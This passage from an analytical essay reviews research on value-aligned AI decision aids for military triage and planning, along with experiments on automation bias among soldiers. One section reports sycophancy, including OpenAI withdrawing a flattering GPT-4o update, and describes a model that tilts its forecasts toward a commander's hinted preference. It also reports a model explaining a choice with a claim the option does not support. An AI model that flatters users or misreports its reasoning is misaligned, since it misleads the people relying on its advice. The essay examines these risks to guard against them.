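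This measure compares overall patterns, so it can miss disagreement about individual cases. Suppose the medic puts a member of their own unit first in five dilemmas out of ten, and the system does so in the other five. The divergence is 0, even though they disagree on all ten. A commander would want to know about such disagreement, so tests of a planning aid should also compare answers case by case.

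An accurate profile also requires many questions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, but used about 12 per attribute in one trial and six in the next. Planning dilemmas take longer to read than triage dilemmas, and at 15 minutes each, 40 of them would take a commander ten hours.

### Steering a language model

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) developed an early steering method in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They used 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert (favouring patients who have behaved well) and utilitarianism (doing the most good overall). Each scenario's writer labelled the answers as high or low on the attribute.

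In one scenario, a rural ambulance crew is loading a seriously injured patient after a shooting at a shop. The crew then learns that the patient is an armed robber and that the clerk the robber shot is inside, equally badly hurt. The ambulance can carry only one of them. Taking the robber counts as high on continuing care, and unloading the robber to take the clerk counts as low.

To steer the model, the researchers gave it one of two opposing instructions before the scenario. One told it to favour patients already under treatment, and the other told it to be readier to switch to new ones. They ran the model five times with each instruction. Each answer given under the wanted instruction earned a vote, and each answer given under the opposing one lost a vote. An invented set of results shows the effect when the target is high continuing care:

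| | Take the robber | Take the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when told to favour current patients | 2 | 3 |
| Answers when told to be ready to switch | 0 | 5 |
| Net votes | 2 | −2 |

The robber wins, even though the model chose the clerk in most runs under both instructions. The subtraction corrects for the model's own leaning by measuring how much its answers changed between the two instructions. If the instructions made no difference, the votes would cancel out.

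Hu and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on high targets and on low ones, so a model that can match only one kind of person scores poorly. Llama 2 13B, a small open model from 2023, scored 43.8 without steering, 74.7 with the instruction alone and 84.3 with the weighted votes. Extra runs with only the wanted instruction did not help, so the opposing instruction was needed. The method hardly improved another model, Falcon 7B, whose score rose from 41.3 to 42.4.

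These scores show that a model can follow a description of an attribute, but not that it can match a real person, because the researchers compared the answers with their own labels. Some of those labels were also doubtful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DecisionFlow* that the 62 scenarios had frequent alignment errors, and they revised the set and expanded it to 200. On the new set, GPT-4 matched 85.5 per cent of high targets and 14.5 per cent of low ones when it answered directly. Their own method has the model list the relevant factors, weight them and add up the results. With it, GPT-4o matched 90.5 per cent of high targets but only 68 per cent of low ones. Officers whose priorities differ from a model's defaults may therefore get a poorer match.

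A model's explanation can also be wrong when its choice matches the target. In another of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, a medic can treat three of six casualties and leave the other three to an inexperienced colleague, or share all six with the colleague. Steered towards risk aversion, Llama 2 chose to split the casualties, which was the labelled answer. It explained that the medic could then focus on the most critical patients, but the option didn't specify which patients the medic would treat. A commander who read only the explanation would have been misled about the option.

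### Later methods

Hu and colleagues had the model choose an answer itself. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separate judging from choosing. Their model scores every option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, with five similar examples as a guide, and a formula then picks the option closest to the target profile:

Distance = √Σ(option's score − target score)²

This makes the system easier to inspect, because a user can see which score led to the choice. But choosing the closest option can turn a mild tendency into a fixed rule. Suppose a medic has a score of 0.6 for favouring their own unit, and each dilemma offers one option that scores 1 and another that scores 0. The first is always closer to 0.6, so the system favours the medic's unit every time. Cohn and colleagues' comparison of whole spreads would show this exaggeration. The formula also uses only the listed attributes,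 so if the designers leave out medical urgency, it has no direct effect on which patient the system chooses.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that shows steered and unsteered systems side by side. In its example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The unsteered model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious. As intended, steering the same model towards high moral desert makes it treat the other patient first because that person has more "moral merit", even though the thief is in greater need.

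Four newer language models averaged between 66 and 75 per cent accuracy on Hu and colleagues' scenarios with steering, and about 50 per cent without it. Steering by social group worked much less well. When Ravichandran and colleagues told the largest model a survey respondent's region, education or income, its average accuracy in predicting opinions rose only from 58.6 to 58.8 per cent. For people earning $100,000 or more, it fell from 70 to 56.4 per cent. An aid that guessed an officer's values from their rank or nationality would probably do badly too, so it seems necessary to question each officer individually.

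### Whether people trust a system that decides as they do

In the first structured trial, Cohn and colleagues recruited 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, and measured how much they valued saving the most lives and how much they valued survivors' quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. For the next study, the team made the dilemmas clearer and changed how it built the profiles. Alignment then predicted trust for the first attribute but not reliably for the second. When the researchers recalculated the scores from that same study by a new method, alignment predicted trust for both.

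The new method may well be better, since it estimates a person's profile from how a larger group answered the same questions. But trying several scoring methods on one set of data makes it more likely that a link will appear by chance. Only a test with new participants could show whether this one did.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report stronger results for four other attributes, tested with 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. Participants saw decisions from a system aligned with them, an unsteered baseline and a system steered towards a profile unlike theirs. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

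When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation, because even a slight preference can decide a forced choice. But participants could not choose to delegate to neither, so the figure does not show how many would have handed over real patients. It is also different from DARPA's 85 per cent target. Kitware, which builds software for the programme, says in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60 to 85 per cent.

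Participants in Cohn and colleagues' trials did not know whether the decisions came from a person or a machine. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used a similar design with British medics in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had assessed was AI, but it gives no results. Hiding the source of the decisions is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, but it does not show whether algorithm aversion would cancel that effect once people know the decisions come from a machine.

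### Why trust does not show better decisions

The trials measured whether participants liked decisions that resembled their own. They could not measure whether the aligned system decided better, because the researchers chose dilemmas without an agreed right answer. A medic with poor judgement would presumably prefer a system with the same poor judgement. The trials do address DARPA's question of whether alignment affects willingness to delegate, which matters because a system that medics refuse to use will not help in a mass-casualty emergency, however good its decisions are.

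An AI's accuracy may matter more to a planner than how closely it matches the planner's values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational user deciding whether to delegate weighs an agent's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of actions open to it. Delegating a particular kind of problem can be the best choice even when the agent's values differ significantly from the user's.

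The two plans for the river crossing show how this can happen. The commander's *a* is 1.1 and *b* is 1, and plan B's real chance of success is 70 per cent. Plan A is better by the commander's values, 41 to 39. An aid that matches those values exactly but puts plan B's chance at 75 per cent recommends plan B, while an aid with the wrong *a* of 0.9 and the right forecast recommends plan A. The commander would probably trust the first aid more after reading its statement of values, but would be worse off following it.

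A useful trial would therefore include some dilemmas with a better and a worse answer, such as a choice between operating on a patient who will die without surgery and one who can safely wait. If participants still preferred the system matched to their priorities when it gave the worse answer, alignment would be causing automation bias.

### Merit and one's own unit

Two attributes in McVay and colleagues' evaluation raise a further problem. Merit focus is how much someone prioritises patients based on the patients' moral responsibility for the situation. A planning aid that copied a strong merit focus might give less weight to residents who had sheltered the defenders, even if those residents had no choice. Affiliation focus is how much someone prioritises patients based on how closely the patients are connected to that person's own unit. An aid that copied a strong affiliation focus might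 keep sending a partner's troops on the most dangerous approach to the town.

Many officers would disown these patterns if they saw them written down. The First Geneva Convention also restricts them. Only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another, so a system that put a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a dying prisoner would break the law, even if it copied its user faithfully. The methods used to match a model to a person's values can also match it to their prejudices. To produce low fairness, Hu and colleagues instructed the model to favour people from its own group and to let its reasoning reflect its "prejudices". That instruction is reasonable in an experiment on whether models can be steered, but it would be alarming as a setting in a deployed aid.

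The best reply is that measuring a tendency also shows it to the person who has it. An officer who learns that they put their own unit first in eight of ten comparable cases can decide whether to accept or reject that tendency. McVay and colleagues found that their assessment predicted how participants behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated, so the profile appears to capture more than how people fill in a questionnaire.

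Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend using conflicts between stated and revealed values in this way. In their example, a hiring manager claims to value educational diversity but mostly chooses graduates of elite universities. An interface could show the manager the conflict, ask why it exists, and let the manager mark the preference as one the system should avoid. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about how best to do this. People readily deny their own biases, so some officers would probably blame the questions for the conflict.

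The same profile can therefore serve as a target for the aid to copy or as a record for the officer to examine. The trials tested the first use. They could test the second by showing participants their profile in plain words and asking whether they would delegate to a colleague who had it. A study of medics by Borders and colleagues, cited by Keswani and colleagues, suggests how participants might respond. Medics who ignored group membership in their own triage were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured members of their own group, although they accepted colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk. Medics with a strong affiliation focus might defend it as loyalty, but they would have to do so openly.

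### Agreement and flattery

An AI model that changes its answers to please the user is called sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. People tend to reward agreement, so training on their approval can teach a model to agree with them.

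An experiment on triage decisions, funded through In the Moment, also found that people favor a decision-maker that agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, had 263 civilians without medical training answer dilemmas, then judge a synthetic decision-maker that made either the same choices or the opposite ones. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when it made the same choices. Displaying its explanations by default, instead of behind a button, made no detectable difference. Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the system, but that interaction was not statistically significant.

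The experimenters fixed each decision-maker's answers in advance, so this was not a study of sycophancy, but it shows why a trust rating is a poor safeguard against sycophancy. A system that guessed what each participant wanted and repeated it would do very well in such a trial. It would also help meet a target for the share of decisions that people delegate.

A fixed profile offers some protection, because the recorded weights stay the same when the commander hints at a preference for plan A. A language model that estimates casualties or writes the explanation could still respond to the hint, perhaps by lowering its estimate of plan B's chance of success. Developers could test for this by running the same planning problem with no stated preference, then with a stated preference for each plan. If the estimates change, the model is responding to the commander's wishes instead of the evidence.

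### Whose values to match

In the Moment aligns systems with individuals or groups, and the choice matters more in planning than in most of these experiments. The commander is the obvious choice because the commander answers for the plan, but the plan also affects soldiers, allies and townspeople who did not choose that commander. If a new commander arrives halfway through a campaign, an aid aligned with the individual might also reverse the priorities behind operations already under way.

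A panel of experts would be less erratic. Dstl envisions medics acting on the decision-making principles of an experienced colleague, which could help novices. Given the trust results, however, a novice who decides differently from the expert will tend to trust the expert's system less, even where the expert is right. Experts also disagree with each other, which is why the programme chose these dilemmas.

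The public also has a claim to have its values considered, since armed forces act in its name. But if opinion is divided, the average may be a value that almost nobody holds, and a survey of the public at home would leave out the people in the town.

An institution can publish its values and let outsiders review them, but official statements are usually too vague to show which of two plans is better. The law has more authority than personal or institutional values, but it permits many plans without ranking them.

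Keswani and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, which allow some variation, from hard ones, which rule out certain reasoning entirely. The best approach seems to be a combination in which the law excludes some plans, the institution sets a permitted range for each weight, and the commander chooses within it. Suppose the institution requires an *a* of at least 1.2 and a *b* of no more than 1.3. Plan B wins when *a* exceeds (1 + *b*)/2, which is then at most 1.15, so plan B wins for every permitted pair of weights. The commander's imperfect self-knowledge would then not affect the result. The forecasts could still be wrong, and the institution would have to defend its range in public.

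### The move to cyber defence

The programme is moving from triage to cybersecurity in its second phase. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested software that defends a simulated network against an attacker. The software's values are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) and availability (keeping services running). These can conflict, because restoring an infected server to a clean state removes the intruder but interrupts the service.

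The researchers first trained an agent to maximise an ordinary defence score, then combined its choices with those of a second policy that protects the chosen value:

Probability of an action = (1 − α) × original agent's probability + α × value policy's probability

If the original agent would restore the database server 10 per cent of the time and the value policy would do so 80 per cent of the time, an α of 0.5 weights them equally and gives 45 per cent. An operator can change α during an attack without retraining anything. With α at 1, nearly all the agent's actions matched the chosen value, but its ordinary defence score fell. Agents that learned the value during training matched it in about 91 per cent of their actions on a network of 16 machines, but largely failed to match it on the biggest networks, which had up to 61 machines.

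The team also tried a version that switched to the value policy only after an attacker had compromised an important server, so it reacted a step late. It matched the value in about 52 per cent of actions, barely more than the 51 per cent for a constant α of 0.5. A planning aid that raised moral concerns only after casualties occurred would also react too late.

Cyber defence resembles military planning more than triage does, because an opponent also acts. The defender had to give up much more success to protect the chosen value when the attacker targeted the servers connected with it. A commander likewise cannot know in advance how much success they will have to give up to spare civilians, because that depends partly on where the enemy places its guns. But the simulated attackers followed scripts and could not learn to exploit the defender's values, as a human enemy would. No people took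 part, so the experiment tested alignment with a written priority, not with a person.

Another DARPA programme, described on the agency's *ASIMOV* page, aims to build benchmarks for how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy would be and how ready a system is to perform in it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the programme that December. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme and compares the planned framework to Technology Readiness Levels, the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. ASIMOV uses military values as its standard instead of one officer's profile, which avoids copying an individual's bias. Its measure of difficulty could be useful in planning if it showed a staff which choices need the most discussion. A benchmark showing that a system is ready for one mission would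 not establish that it can advise on a whole campaign.

### From triage to an operational plan

A medic in these tests chooses from a short list written by someone else, but a planning staff has to come up with its own options. An aid that helps with this can affect the outcome before anyone compares scores. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which AI determines which options reach a commander at all. If an aid discarded every draft that was far from the commander's profile, a commander who usually favours their own troops might never see plan B. They could not correct this bias by rejecting the aid's advice, because plan B would already have been discarded. An aid should therefore always include at least one lawful plan that someone with different priorities would prefer.

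The attributes may not carry over from medics to commanders either. A medic's tolerance for personal risk concerns the medic's own life, while a brigade commander mostly risks other people's. A medic who ignores unit membership when choosing between two casualties might still accept more danger for a partner's soldiers than for their own as a commander. Researchers also can't assume that a commander weighs a plan by adding up scores. Keswani and colleagues report that many people interviewed about moral choices used threshold rules, such as refusing any option above a certain level of harm. A formula with a single *a* cannot represent such a rule.

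Delegation is also harder to justify when there is time to deliberate. When 50 casualties arrive at once, a medic may have to let software handle some of them or leave them waiting. A staff with a day to plan can argue about the choice itself, so it has less need for a substitute for the commander and more need for a tool that exposes assumptions. Among their questions for future research, McVay and colleagues ask whether such systems could help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action. To find out, researchers would have to give some staffs an aid that matches their commander and others an aid that challenges the commander's profile, then have independent judges compare the plans.

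## Experiments with military personnel who receive AI advice

Four experiments partly approximate such a trial. In each, soldiers or officer trainees received advice from an AI system, or something presented as one, and researchers recorded whether their decisions changed. The results seem to conflict. Cadets in one study readily changed their minds about whose lives to spare, but in another, labels identifying what was on trainees' screens had no detectable effect on their decisions.

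### Advice about whose lives to spare

Only *Robots in the moral loop* tested moral advice. The researchers randomly assigned 62 US cadets on a military strategy course to work for three months with either a robot with a humanlike face (41 cadets) or a person in the same role (21 cadets). The robot or person helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The cadets then faced the graded war dilemma described earlier, reduced to five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

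Participants first chose without advice. Their AI assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which in this dilemma meant killing the civilians, and they chose again. They then received a second recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths even though more soldiers would die, and chose a third time.

Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation: 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer.

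The results for the robot and human advisers matched closely, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. Everyone also received the recommendations as text, which may have made the source easy to overlook. One cadet in the human adviser's group could not remember who the adviser was.

Some cadets objected to the robot in principle. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another called it a program that sees only the end goal. Yet cadets who received the robot's advice changed their answers as often as the other cadets did. Officers' stated trust in an aid may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

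### Persuasion, compliance or second thoughts

The recommendation may have persuaded the cadets who changed their answers, but they may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted, or thought again because they were asked the same question twice. One cadet explained the change as following the assistant's "request", which sounds more like compliance than conviction. Such openly deferential explanations never made up more than 8 per cent of the total. About half of the cadets justified their second answer by the number of lives it would save, but this is weak evidence of persuasion, because the recommendation had just given them that reason, and the people in the Swedish park also argued fluently for opinions they had not held.

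The design cannot separate these explanations. The paper describes no group that answered three times without advice, and every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. Most cadets leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the second recommendation pushed them in a direction they already favoured. If the order had been reversed, the first recommendation might have changed few answers and the second many.

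The researchers call the return towards the first answer a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own norms. The results fit this only in part, because a cadet returning to a settled value should stop at their original answer, but 19 of the 62 finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one finished less protective. Of the 14 cadets who changed at first and did not return to their original answer, at least 13 moved past it to a more protective one. Many cadets may simply have followed the latest advice.

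A better experiment would randomise the order, include a group that received no advice, and retest everyone a month later. It would also present the dilemma before the three months of teamwork. The researchers say it is unclear how much that period contributed, and a stranger's written advice might have worked just as well.

Even if the effect was mostly compliance, it matters for ethical decision aids, because officers also try to satisfy the people they work for. The first recommendation pointed towards deliberately killing civilians, which the law forbids regardless of the totals. Several cadets refused for roughly that reason, and one stopped short of the most extreme option because choosing it "would make me a monster". But about half of the cadets changed their answer, nearly all towards more civilian deaths. Designers therefore cannot leave the legal screening described earlier to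 the aid's users.

*Robots in the moral loop* recommends presenting competing values together. At the river crossing, the aid would show the arguments for sparing soldiers and for sparing civilians on the same page. A commander who saw them one at a time might change their mind twice and end up with whichever came last.

### Labels on things a gunner can see

A decision aid would also supply facts. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether simple factual labels improve decisions to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes armed and sometimes holding a phone or camera.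 Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels imitating vision AI, software that detects and names objects in a picture. The researchers made some labels correct and others incorrect. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. In a longer account of the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see.

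Confident people can still be wrong. For the clearer footage in one set of clips, the researchers' estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the stranger held a camera, assuming the statistical model is an ordinary logistic one. A correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes, so the trainees seem to have ignored help they needed.

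In the other set, trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time on the clearer footage, so labels could improve their accuracy only slightly. The odds of a correct decision there were about twice as high with correct labels as with incorrect ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. With 81 people, the experiment was also too small to show that labels make no difference.

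The researchers had also told the trainees that the labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that this warning may have led some to ignore the labels, and that even without a warning people may trust their own judgment of what they see more than an unfamiliar tool. Because every trainee received the warning, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Warning only half of them would have helped to separate the two.

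### Following wrong advice and refusing right advice

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same group, so an experiment should measure both. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to do this with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. In May 2025, the cadets looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and used the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They usually then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The suggestions were randomly right or wrong.

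The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The paper's text says cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers and the public 11.6 per cent, but its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets switched about three fifths as often as the public.

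| Adviser | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

These figures use the lower set of rates. Cadets cared much more about how well tested the adviser was described as being than about whether it was a machine. In this experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which a contractor could also make in a brochure. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as better-calibrated trust, which would be right if the descriptions were accurate.

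To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's suggestion against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9 per cent for the public. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

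Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it is more accurate than people. These attitudes are consistent with that explanation, since good training should produce them.

The two groups differed in other ways, however. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public had identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. When two people disagree on a two-way question and their errors are independent, the one who is right more often is more likely to be correct. Someone who is guessing therefore has good reason to accept advice, so some of the public's "automation bias" may have been sensible. The gap between the groups remained after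 the adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill didn't fully explain it. But ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and the cadets had been using such tools for years. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of recognising aircraft, but such knowledge may still affect whether people trust an algorithm's advice.

### Did half the cadets reject good advice?

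Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. On these figures, aversion was far more common than automation bias, and military training did not reduce it.

The measure probably greatly exaggerates aversion to algorithms. It counts as aversion any round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. The analysis covers 516 of the cadets' rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received AI advice that agreed and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

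The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they already had the right answer in about 200 of these. By this rough calculation, perhaps only 30 of the 229 recorded cases of aversion were real refusals of a correction. The number of real refusals would be higher if time pressure made the cadets less accurate, but it would still be well below 229. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

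The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that these cadets seldom changed a correct identification because of an AI's advice. It also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the AI's output left it out. These errors are probably the greater danger in planning. A staff can dispute a casualty estimate that looks too low, but if the aid omits the families sheltering in a school, nobody may think to check for them.

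### Intelligence for a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, had many more participants and a task closer to real operations. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, leaves open whether participants would defer more to AI or to human analysts.

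Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI decision support system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, this challenges widespread fears that soldiers will defer to machines.

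The challenge is serious because legal and ethical writers often assume such deference without testing it. But a comparison between AI and human sources cannot show whether participants trusted either source too much. Suppose that officers should approve 40 of 100 proposed strikes. If they approve 70 when a human analyst recommends them and 55 when an AI does, they trust the AI less but still approve 15 too many. Calling the difference "aversion" also assumes that the AI deserved as much trust as the analyst, and many people would want stronger evidence from an unfamiliar system before approving a strike likely to kill civilians.

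The result also concerns recommendations to attack, where distrusting the machine led to fewer strikes and so probably to less immediate harm to civilians. An ethical decision aid would often warn against an attack instead. If officers discounted those warnings for the same reason, more civilians would die. But they might welcome a warning even from a source they distrust, since wrongly holding back seems safer than wrongly attacking. An experiment could easily test this by having the same system recommend a strike to half of the participants and advise the other half against it.

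Officers' scepticism about individual strikes may not limit the total number. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. At that rate the system would find more than 18,000 a year, so even officers who rejected nine in ten would approve over 1,800.

Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. Its participants also knew that no one would die, which may have made it easier to take their time or reject a strike. In a real operation, an officer might have a queue of targets waiting and a superior pressing for faster decisions.

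### When explanations help

In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced the aversion, and according to Shereshevsky, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. According to the abstract, the explanatory features also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. People who know little about a recommendation may judge it by its source, and rely on the source less once they can examine the evidence.

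Closing the gap in approval between AI and human recommendations does not necessarily improve decisions. Suppose 20 of a machine's 100 recommended strikes are mistaken, and adding an explanation raises the number approved from 55 to 70, the same as for human analysts. The 15 extra approvals might include none of the mistakes or consist entirely of them. To find out, researchers would have to include bad recommendations with convincing explanations and test whether participants could distinguish them from good ones.

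Other evidence on explanations is mixed. In the triage experiment with civilians described earlier, showing explanations by default had no detectable effect on trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best against automation bias made users think critically about the output and check it independently.

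Explanations therefore seem most useful when they give the user something to check. "Plan B has a 75 per cent chance of success because the defenders are demoralised" mostly gives the commander a second claim to accept. An aid could instead show the three intelligence reports behind that claim, their dates, and the fact that two of them come from the same prisoner. An intelligence officer could question that evidence within minutes. The commander might then trust the aid less, which would be appropriate if the evidence was poor.

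### Why the results differ

The four experiments asked people to do different things, and they differed especially in what participants could see for themselves.

| Participants | What the AI supplied | Their own evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 US cadets | A view on whose lives to spare | None that could settle the question | About half changed their answer |
| 81 Australian trainees | The name of an object | A view of the same object | No detectable effect |
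| 236 West Point cadets | The identity of an aircraft | A brief and sometimes obscured view | Few switched |
| 2,015 Israeli personnel | Intelligence for a strike | Only what the source reported | Approved fewer strikes than on human intelligence |

People relied least on the machine when they could look for themselves, as the Australian and West Point trainees could. Whether the source was human mattered to the Israeli participants, who could not inspect the target and so had to decide how far to trust the source. A planning staff is usually in the same position, because it cannot look at a screen to see whether the defenders will withdraw next week.

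The war dilemma differs from the others because it has no correct answer. Nobody can measure the reliability of a recommendation to spare soldiers over civilians, so automation bias and algorithm aversion do not fit it well. The cadets who followed the recommendation may have been too easily led or may have recognised a good argument, and no score can show which. An ethical decision aid would give both forecasts and moral recommendations, often in one sentence. If it recommends plan B because the plan will probably succeed and will spare 30 civilians, the commander can check the forecast against a record of past forecasts, but must personally judge whether sparing 30 civilians justifies the deaths of 15 more soldiers. The aid should display the forecast and the moral recommendation separately so that commanders do not trust its moral recommendations just because its forecasts have been accurate.

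High stakes can explain only part of the pattern. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, which fits the stronger aversion at high collateral damage. But the war dilemma had the highest stakes, with millions of deaths, and produced the most changes. Perhaps numbers that large feel unreal. The cadets also had no particular target or chain of command to worry about, while the Israeli personnel used a replica of a system that some of them might one day be held accountable for using.

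Warnings probably mattered too. The Australian trainees were told that labels could be wrong, and the West Point cadets switched almost half as often when the adviser was still in testing. A general warning lowers trust in all of a system's output, including the parts that deserve trust. A planning aid should instead report its accuracy for each kind of output, for example 90 per cent for forecasts of border closures but only 55 per cent for forecasts of enemy withdrawals.

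Experience may also explain some of the differences, but none of the experiments isolates it. The cadets in the war dilemma experiment were 19 years old on average. The Israeli participants probably knew more about targeting and may have read about the controversy over AI systems in Gaza. Researchers could test the effect of experience by giving the same task to cadets, captains and colonels.

### From one person to a planning staff

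In all four experiments, participants decided alone, usually within seconds or minutes, and chose between options that someone else had written. They did not have to predict an opponent's reaction or deal with a plan that was going wrong. None of the experiments tested a commander and staff planning over several days.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers closer in rank to commanders. The officers were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and their jobs include linking tactical operations to strategy. The survey described AI systems for strategic decisions, varied the systems' features and measured how much the officers trusted them. Officers trusted AI more if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, remained under some human control and was subject to oversight, particularly international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians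 and soldiers against the success of the mission.

An ethical decision aid could have all of these features, so senior officers might be willing to try one. But Lushenko measured attitudes towards imaginary systems, and such attitudes can be a poor guide to behaviour, as they were for the cadets who distrusted the robot's morals.

Working in a group could either reduce or increase errors. Staff members have different specialities, so a logistics officer may notice that a plan needs more fuel than the brigade has. But Lushenko points out that military leaders set norms that affect whether their subordinates adopt AI. If the commander openly admires the aid, a captain who doubts its casualty estimate may keep quiet. According to Kahn and colleagues, if a headquarters adopts procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the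 organisation, and training individuals to resist automation bias will not prevent them.

As a staff passes information along, its source can also get lost. Suppose the aid estimates 10 civilian deaths for plan B, an analyst copies the figure into a slide, and the chief of staff briefs it. The commander may then treat it as the staff's own estimate. Participants in the Israeli experiments were more cautious because they knew that the intelligence came from a machine. A commander could lack that caution if the slide omits the source.

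In a full trial, researchers could plant an error in the aid, such as a casualty estimate that contradicts a patrol report in the staff's own files, and count how many staffs notice it. If 40 per cent of staffs caught the error with an ordinary aid and 80 per cent with one that showed its evidence, the researchers would need about 45 staffs in total to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 14 officers per staff, as in the conventional staff at the Command and General Staff College, the trial would require more than 600 officers for several days.

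A smaller experiment could test the handover alone. All commanders would receive the same estimate of 10 deaths for plan B. One group would hear that the estimate came from the aid, a second that it came from the staff, and a third that the staff had taken it from the aid. If the second group questioned the estimate least, headquarters that use such an aid would have a good reason to name the source whenever they pass on its estimates.

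## What is known from systems used in war

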